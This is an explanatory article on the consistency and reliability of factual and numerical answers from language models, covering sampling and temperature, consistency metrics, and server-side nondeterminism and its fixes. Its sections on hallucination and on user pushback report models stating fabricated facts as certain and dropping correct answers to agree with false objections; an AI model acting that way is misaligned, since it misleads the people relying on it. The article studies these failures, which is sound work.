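# Consistency and reliability of numerical and factual answers from large language models

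## How a language model answers a factual question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them for dates, quantities and other facts. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones can look just as exact and can change when someone asks again. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts the model returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

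Newer models make the same kind of mistake, though less often than early ones. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's assistant gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

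### From question to answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe how a language model answers a question. Software first splits the question, together with any standing instructions from the developer, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model, a large neural network, processes the whole sequence and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" has a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, so does "Darwin". This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response. Unless the developer has connected a search engine or some other tool,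 the process does not include looking up a record or checking the finished answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides each score u by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

The lower the temperature, the wider the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four possible tokens, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, it falls to 0.27, almost level with the other three.

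Most systems draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time. However, Ansari (2026) found in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that two machines running identical models disagreed on the top answer in about 6% of cases.

### How a flat distribution yields an exact date

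Suppose a model's training has left it with no information about a person's birthday, and all 365 dates are equally probable. The model still builds its answer token by token. Assume, for simplicity, that the day is one token and the month another. The day "15" occurs in twelve of the 365 dates, so it has a probability of 12/365, or about 3%. Once "15" is in place, each of the twelve months has a probability of 1/12. Multiplying the two gives 1/365 for "15-06", the same as for any other date. (Ansari calculates the probability of whole numbers in real models in much the same way, with one further factor for the chance that the model stops at that point. Without it, the figure for "1" would include cases where the model was on its way to writing "17".)

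The user sees only "15-06" and not its probability, so a date with a probability of 0.99 would look the same. A flat distribution over dates does not automatically lead the model to answer "I don't know". That answer is also a string of tokens, and the model produces it only if training has made it probable enough relative to the dates.

Three random draws from a flat distribution would give three different dates more than 99% of the time, with a less than 1% chance that any of them was right. DeepSeek-V3's answers are consistent with this, but three answers are far too few to establish that its distribution was flat. For example, "01-01" might be a default that the model gives more often than other dates.

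At temperature zero, the same lack of knowledge would produce a consistent answer. If one date had a probability of 0.4% and every other date slightly less, the software would pick that date on every run, even though almost nothing supported it.

### How training shapes the probabilities

A model acquires its probabilities in two broad stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A base model also has no particular tendency to follow instructions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

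Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked the one they prefer. In one pair from the textbook, the preferred response is a short definition of malaria and the other is "I don't know what malaria is". Developers also reward the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This last kind of training has produced models that write out reasoning before their final answer. They generate the reasoning token by token, just as they generate the answer, and it affects the answer because the model predicts each new token from the text before it.

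Post-training can also make a model strongly prefer one answer when there is no reason to prefer any. Ansari asked models for a random whole number within a range and measured how unevenly they spread probability across the numbers, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to almost 1 (everything on one number). For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's small model gemma-3-4b scored 0.135 and the post-trained version scored 0.966. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", the post-trained version gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places. In all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison, the post-trained version spread probability less evenly than its base model.

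*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar result from repeated sampling. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, its main model picked 42 in 78% of cases. When the researchers ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases. Both experiments show that a model can give the same answer most of the time without any evidence for it. They don't show what happens when a model doesn't know a fact, because a request for a random number has no correct answer.

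### Fabrication, accuracy, abstention and calibration

A fabrication is a specific, plausible but false statement given as fact. A misspelling is an error but not a fabrication. Most papers call fabrications "hallucinations", although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they are fundamentally different from human hallucinations.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Most tests count abstention as a failure to answer correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model states something false. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their scores imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, and abstained on 7%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were about 37%, 30% and 33%.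 GPT-5 was more accurate but also gave many more false answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the person relying on it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate answers. Suppose it assigns each date a probability of 1/365 of being a person's birthday. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date would be right about one time in 365, but if the model picks a date at random and states it as fact, it will almost always be wrong. The low probability is useful only if it leads to a response such as abstaining or warning the user.

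### Why consistency is not accuracy

Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, whether or not the answer is right. In the invented example in the table below, a user asks a model three questions ten times each. Consistency in the table is the share of each question's ten answers that match the most common one.

| Question | Answers | Consistency | Accuracy |
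|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989, ten times | 100% | 100% |
| In what year did a certain village bridge open? (Correct answer: 1931) | 1913, ten times | 100% | 0% |
| When is a little-known chemist's birthday? | One wrong date twice, seven other wrong dates once each, the correct date once | 20% | 10% |

The model gives the same wrong answer about the bridge nearly every time, which is called a consistent error. Someone who saw only the answers could not distinguish it from the correct answer about the Berlin Wall. The answers about birthdays vary, which at least gives the user some warning that they may be wrong.

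Across all 30 answers, accuracy is 37% and average consistency is 73%. If the user sets the temperature to zero and the model always gives its most common answer to each question, consistency rises to 100% but accuracy drops to 33%, because the model no longer makes the one lucky guess that got the birthday right. The consistency score also depends on the formula. Counting the pairs of answers that agree would give the birthday question a score of 1 in 45, or about 2%, instead of 20%, so consistency figures from different studies may not be comparable.

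Consistency and accuracy are also separate in real models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions, using five styles of prompt. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate. On 77 of 200 multiple-choice questions, it chose the same wrong option all five times. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy only modestly, even though many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

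The medical study describes consistency and accuracy as independent, which probably goes too far. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which covers 26 small and medium models, found that models with almost identical accuracy differed greatly in consistency. But it also found that the more accurate models tended to be more accurate on the questions they answered consistently. A consistent answer may therefore be more trustworthy from a strong model than from a weak one, but it can still be wrong.

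### Remembered figures, estimates and counts

Numerical answers come about in different ways, and the differences affect both how they go wrong and how someone can check them.

A remembered figure is a number that a model has to reproduce from its training because the question does not contain it, such as a birthday, the year of a treaty or the height of a mountain. There is normally one correct value, which can be checked in a reference work. An answer that is close to that value is still wrong, even if it is a birthday that is off by only one day.

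An estimate is a number, such as the number of dentists in a medium-sized city, that the model has to work out from related knowledge because no text states it or the model cannot reproduce the text that does. An estimate is better judged by how close it is to the truth than by whether it matches exactly, and it should usually be given as a range. The wording of an answer may not show whether the model recalled the number or estimated it. If a model gives a town's population as 48,312, it may be reproducing a census figure, or it may have produced a plausible size and filled in the remaining digits.

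When a question asks for a count of items in the prompt, the prompt contains all the information needed to answer it. A wrong count therefore contradicts the prompt itself rather than facts about the outside world, as a wrong birthday does. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and answers from other assistants went as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens, for instance D/EEP/SEE/K, and not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, went through the word letter by letter and reached the right number.

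Researchers have proposed five explanations for answers that are false, unstable or both. The first is that the same model can give different answers to the same question because of how computers carry out the arithmetic. The second is that some facts appear so rarely in the training data that a model can only guess, an argument that goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The third, which competes with the second, is that models have stored many of these facts but fail to recall them. The fourth is that training rewards guessing over abstaining, and the fifth is that models handle exact numbers poorly. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they imply different answers to four questions: whether remembered and estimated quantities fail in the same way as other facts, whether a model can tell when it does not know, whether disagreement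 between its answers reveals fabrication, and whether search, calculation and other outside checks solve the problem.

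## How much answers change when a question is repeated, reworded or challenged

Researchers test whether a model's answers are stable by repeating a question exactly, rewording it, asking it again a day later, or telling the model that its answer was wrong. A model that gives stable answers in one of these tests can still change its answers in another.

### Measuring consistency

Suppose a researcher asks one question R times, and answer a comes back nₐ times. The simplest measure, already used in the example of the village bridge, is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

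most common share = (largest nₐ) ÷ R

Another is the chance that two runs picked at random give the same answer:

pair agreement = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [R(R − 1)]

| Ten answers to one question | Most common share | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 100% | 100% |
| Nine the same, one different | 90% | 80% |
| Eight the same, the other two matching each other | 80% | 64% |
| Five of one answer, five of another | 50% | 44% |
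| Five of one answer, five others all different | 50% | 22% |

The last two rows have the same most common share, although one model gave two different answers and the other gave six. Only pair agreement reflects this difference.

To take account of whether the answers are right, some researchers report correctness on every try:

correct every time = questions with all R answers right ÷ all questions

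Under this measure, a single wrong answer in ten attempts counts as a failure, so the score drops as the number of attempts grows. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt will be right five times in a row 86% of the time and ten times in a row 74% of the time. A claim that a model is "right every time" therefore means little without the number of attempts.

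### The same question, word for word

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, from IBM Research Brazil, is one of the more thorough tests of plain repetition. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice general-knowledge questions with four options, asking each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), typically answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently at low temperatures. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent. The table gives results for two models from each size group at the lowest and highest temperatures tested.

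| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Consistently answered | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 65% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 62% | 50% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 49% | 74% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 81% | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 81% | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 83% | 96% | 15% |
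| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82% | 87% | 10% |

Raising the temperature barely changed the small models' accuracy but made their individual answers much less stable. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of questions answered both consistently and correctly fell by about a quarter, from 58% to 43%, while consistent errors fell by about two thirds. The larger drop in errors came from the lower average probability of the model's wrong answers, which a little extra randomness was enough to change, and not from any gain in knowledge. The bigger models' errors were more persistent. Llama 3.3 70B still gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 16% of the questions.

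The nine-out-of-ten rule is somewhat noisy. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 90% of the time, the question would pass only about 74% of such tests, even with no change in the model. This noise could partly explain small differences between two models' scores, but not the gap between 50% and 94%.

The IBM researchers conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models. That holds for their own test, in which each answer was one letter. Longer answers leave more room for disagreement, as Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found with much stronger systems in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*. They picked 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from a collection of real chatbot conversations and sent each ten times to five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ran at their default settings, which included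 web search for the three named here.

Two correct pieces of advice rarely use the same words, so Kim and colleagues could not just count matching answers. For each question, they wrote a checklist of points that a good reply should cover, and had models pull out the sentences in each reply that dealt with those points. Another program then graded how far the sentences from one reply logically supported or contradicted those from another. The consistency score for each question was the average over all 45 pairs of its ten replies. This is in effect pair agreement, with a graded judgement instead of a yes or no.

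GPT-5.5 gave good enough replies to 98% of the questions and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, to only 47%. Yet Llama 4 Scout was the most consistent of the five models. Even on questions where the commercial models' replies were good on average, separate runs sometimes conflicted. Some replies contradicted each other, while others differed only in how specific they were, which is much less of a problem for the person asking. Some of the variation may have come from the web searches, since two runs can turn up different pages. The study measures what a typical user would see and does not isolate the model's own contribution to the variation.

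### A different wording

Researchers knew before chat assistants existed that wording affects factual answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) cite Jiang and colleagues (2020) and Elazar and colleagues (2021) as observing that a paraphrase can change which facts a model gives. Later studies often measured only overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers.

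Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured the switching itself, which they call prompt multiplicity. They ran 16 open models on eight sets of factual questions and changed how each question was presented, for example by altering the instructions or shuffling the options, while leaving its content alone. They then calculated what they call ambiguity:

ambiguity = questions on which any two versions of the prompt produce different choices ÷ all questions

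Instead of having the models write out answers, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to every option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as its answer. This involved no random sampling of tokens, so the changes they recorded came from the prompts.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX changed its choice between prompts on 52% of the questions, although its accuracy of 29.0% varied by only about 0.4 percentage points. Two other older models, Pythia 12B and Bloom 7.1B, changed their choices on 50% and 56% of the questions, also with nearly constant accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all three models changed their choices less often, on 18% to 23% of the questions. Their accuracy there was lower, at 20% to 23%, so most of the answers that stayed the same were wrong. A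 model can learn a firm wrong answer from a popular myth because the myth appears in many texts, but it may have no firm answer about an obscure medical detail.

One medical question drew inconsistent answers from one model and a consistently wrong answer from another. The question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain, and a test for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B picked different treatments when researchers shuffled the options. The post-trained version always picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of the correct answer, amoxicillin. On an ordinary test with one fixed order of options, both models had made the same mistake.

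Ganesh and colleagues also sorted questions by pair agreement, counting an answer as stable if the responses to two randomly chosen prompts matched at least 80% of the time. By that standard, the models were both stable and correct on only 15% to 20% of questions in the medical and misconception sets, although their accuracy was 25% to 30%. A good part of their measured accuracy therefore depended on how the questions were laid out. However, this is clearest in models that are small or several years old and could answer few of the medical questions, so the figures reflect guessing more than how current assistants handle facts they have learned.

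The best evidence on the strongest current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model, which was not Google's, scored 92.4% for consistent correctness.

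The drop of about 11 points means that on at least a tenth of the questions, a typical top model was right on one attempt and wrong on another attempt or a close variant. If the models had failed the same few questions every time and answered the rest perfectly, the stricter rule would not have changed their scores. The test combines repetition with rewording, so the drop cannot be attributed to either alone. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test does not mainly measure memory. Still, the results show that high accuracy on easy questions can hide a fair amount of instability, even in models that would have looked nearly perfect in the IBM experiment.

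### A different day

A chatbot's answer to a question may change from one day to the next, and users usually cannot tell why. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact built a test to measure this. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, published before the charity had results, defines consistency as giving materially the same answer to the same question over time and across different wordings. The test also scores chatbots on whether their claims are accurate and current, whether they cite good sources and admit uncertainty, and whether they handle matters of democratic importance fairly.

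For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Fact checkers then compared the responses to 22 of the questions with benchmark answers they had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. More often, they presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, an error that would count as consistent under any of the formulas above if a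 chatbot repeated it every day.

A chatbot's answer should change when the facts change. If the government raises a benefit rate on Monday, Sunday's answer and Monday's can differ and both be right, and repeating the old figure on Monday would be wrong. If the facts have not changed, the company may have replaced the model, a web search may have found a better page, or the software may have randomly selected different tokens.

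Chance alone can produce many of these changes. If a chatbot had a fixed, independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day, it would be wrong on about seven days out of 70. It would also switch between right and wrong about 12 times, since the probability that two consecutive answers differ in correctness is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Someone who compared only two consecutive days could easily mistake a switch from wrong to right for a correction. To rule out chance, a researcher would have to ask the question several times each day and check whether answers from different days differ more than answers from the same day.

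Answers can also stay wrong after better information has appeared. The charity Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own fact checks.

### A user who disagrees

In real conversations, people often dispute a model's answer. Dutta and colleagues tested how models respond when the objection is false. They began with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two different wordings. They then proposed a plausible wrong answer over four turns: first a contradiction, then a confident assertion, then repeated insistence, and finally an appeal to authority. They stopped as soon as the model explicitly accepted the false answer.

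Eight small models accepted it in 52% to 96% of cases. The researchers ran them at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain the changes. After a model gave in, the researchers asked the question again, once in the same conversation and once in a new one.

| Model | Questions right in both wordings | Accepted the false answer | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right when asked in a new conversation |
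|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 87 (90%) | 54% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 159 (55%) | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 300 (96%) | 8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 67 | 62 (93%) | 100% | 87% |

Llama 3.2 3B and the DeepSeek model switched from right to wrong answers about equally often when challenged. The DeepSeek model always returned to the right answer within the same conversation, whereas Llama usually repeated the wrong one until the question was asked in a new conversation. The follow-up question was worded differently in the same and new conversations, which could explain part of the difference in results. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's failures, using an identical final question. Llama answered 16 correctly with the full argument still in the conversation, and 42 when the earlier text contained only the original question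 and a neutral acknowledgement. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the corresponding differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27 percentage points more often when the objections came one after another than when they arrived together near the end, even though it had the same number of chances to respond. It gave in only three times under ordinary disagreement without the escalating script. The very high rates in the table therefore reflect determined pressure on small models, and would be a poor estimate of how often a model gives in to a mild "are you sure?" Some of the automatically prepared test items were also faulty. Two of the researchers checked 690 of them and kept 457, and when they reran the experiment on 300 of these, the rates ranged from 41% to 100%.

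Larger models also change correct answers when challenged. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The word "eventually" in the headline suggests repeated challenges, and a test that continues until a model gives in will record more failures than one that stops after a single challenge.

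A user can also introduce a mistake by building it into the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers wrote 150 new multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six BBC regional services. Many of the chatbots scored above 90%, but they became much less reliable when a question's premise was slightly wrong. This suggests that a model can fail to correct a user's error even when the user isn't insisting on it. The study does not measure day-to-day consistency, because the questions were new each day.

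A model is sometimes right to change its answer when challenged. One that never did so would score perfectly in these experiments but would be useless to someone who had found a real mistake. Dutta and colleagues point to other benchmarks that test both false and valid corrections, which is needed to tell good judgement from stubbornness.

### Why rates from different tasks do not compare

These percentages can't be used to rank all the conditions by how unstable they make a model, partly because some agreement happens by chance. If a model picks evenly at random among k possible answers, two of its answers will match with a probability of 1/k. That is 25% for a question with four options and less than 0.3% for a birthday, so a model that is only guessing would look nearly a hundred times more consistent on the multiple-choice question.

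The number of attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of departing from its usual answer each time a question is reworded. With five wordings, about 23% of questions would show at least one change, and with twenty, about 64% would. Ambiguity, as Ganesh and colleagues define it, can rise but not fall as researchers add prompts. Pair agreement doesn't systematically change with the number of prompts, so it is safer for comparing experiments that use different numbers of them.

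A percentage depends just as much on which questions are counted. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, the smallest DeepSeek model gave in on 20 of the 22 questions it had first answered correctly in both wordings, which is 91% of those questions but 1.3% of all 1,500. To compare three sizes of Qwen fairly, the researchers had to use only the 78 questions that all three had first answered correctly. On those, the largest model gave in 45 percentage points less often than the smallest.

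Finally, studies differ in what they count as the same answer. Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, and dates are nearly as easy once "3 July" and "July 3" are treated as the same. Researchers must decide whether 48,000 and 48,312 agree as estimates of a city's population, and whether two pieces of advice on passwords mean the same thing. A looser rule gives the same set of answers a higher consistency score.

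## The view that variation is an engineering fault

Some engineers regard a model as faulty software if it gives different answers to the same question at temperature zero. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, so the same input should produce the same scores and, at temperature zero, the same tokens. On this view, any variation comes from how companies run models on their servers, and they can remove it. The best-known statement of this view is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It criticises the habit of dismissing small numerical differences on the grounds that language models are random anyway: "We reject this defeatism." *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) likewise calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit".

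### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, not 1,253.4. Ordinary 64-bit numbers hold about 16 digits, but writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 in full takes 22, so the computer drops the 0.1. The result of a longer sum can then depend on which step comes first:

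(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

This example is extreme, but smaller discrepancies are common. Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly added the same eight numbers in random order and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

A language model adds up a great many numbers for every token, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that outputs at temperature zero varied substantially in BF16 and hardly at all in a 32-bit format.

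### How other people's requests can change an answer

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way and gets the same total every time, so if the total varies, something must be changing the order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), and all the results were identical. This counts against a popular explanation, which was that the order changes because the GPU's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

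The order of additions changes because of batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch rises and falls with demand. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation and divide the work among processors in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, two processors share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough work without sharing, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence.

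Suppose a is 100, the other three numbers are 0.4 each, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The shared method gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The sequential method rounds back down to 100 after every addition. The contents of the other requests don't affect either result.

Such differences rarely change the text, because the highest-scoring token usually leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that where Yuan and colleagues saw answers diverge, the probabilities of the top two tokens differed by a fraction of a percentage point. Once one token differs, the model predicts every later token from a different text.

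In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time and then again under a normal load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### What researchers found in 2024

Researchers measured the problem before they could explain it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature zero. Accuracy differed between runs by as much as 15 percentage points. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions. The older GPT-3.5 did so for 89% of them, although its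 median accuracy was 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

The study is often cited for a larger figure, a gap of up to 70% between best and worst performance, which is easy to misread as a gap between individual runs. Mixtral, an open model, answered 75% of the mathematics questions correctly in at least one run but only 3% correctly in every run, and no single run scored close to either figure.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause because the models ran on other companies' servers. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output stopped varying, which suggested that the serving software was responsible. They also found that longer answers were less stable. This fits the rounding explanation, because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, an answer of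 10 tokens would change about 1% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a date given on its own, but it has many more chances to change one that follows long reasoning.

### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's correct birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the answers first differed in wording, not fact.

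He then replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The test used only one prompt, but it is strong evidence about the cause because the model and the question had not changed. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

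Other developers adopted the idea quickly. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM, SGLang's main open-source rival, now has one too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the slowdown as minimal.

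Independent tests of the general-purpose modes found larger slowdowns. In one experiment by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one request needed reproducible output, all 11 had to go through the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes only that request's tokens in fixed-size blocks. If a token doesn't match, the software discards it and everything after it and continues from the recomputed version. With LLM-42, the rate rose to 911.

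Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batch instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server but wastes computation on a quiet one. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from switching between them. Detent holds constant the few settings that control the switching.

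| Tested by | System | Cost compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant kernels, improved version | 62% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, large offline jobs | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of both programs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the delay per token |
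| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the delay per token |

The rows come from different models, machines and workloads. Some of the longest delays in the last study occurred on servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing. Even so, Detent's results suggest that most of the slowdown came from early designs rather than from reproducibility itself.

Besides varying the batch size, servers split long prompts into chunks and reuse earlier calculations, and both can change the order of addition. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang produced exactly the same scores under all these conditions. With one exception, the modes did well on a Llama model, but on Google's Gemma 3 4B each mode failed some tests of every kind. None of 90 comparisons matched when the researchers changed how vLLM split the prompt. The test was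 strict, since a mismatch in the last digit of a score usually changes no words. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but ran more slowly than the standard software.

Developers have another reason to accept the drawbacks of exact arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding differences between the two can ruin the result. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a method already known to be unstable. The model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software, but it reached 0.843 when both programs used identical arithmetic.

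### What commercial providers promise

Someone who runs an open model can switch on a deterministic mode, but customers of the large commercial services can use only the settings the provider offers. Several providers let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. OpenAI introduced its seed setting in 2023 as a "best effort" and said determinism was not guaranteed. Developers report in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, that OpenAI has since deprecated the setting in one interface and left it out of the newer one.

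Google Cloud also offers a seed but doesn't guarantee identical answers, and its Japanese documentation has the same wording next to an example for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, so developers can't set it to zero.

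### What identical output leaves unsolved

There is strong evidence that engineers can remove variation at temperature zero. Removing it does not necessarily make answers more accurate, and Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require correct output.

Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the load changed the text of 790 solutions but only 33 final answers, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's deterministic mode, accuracy was 93.6%, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load. For Llama 3.1 70B, the load changed 16 final answers, again with almost no effect on accuracy. These tests used mathematics problems rather than rare facts, but deterministic mode adds no knowledge to a model, so there is no reason to expect it to correct a birthday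 that the model never learned.
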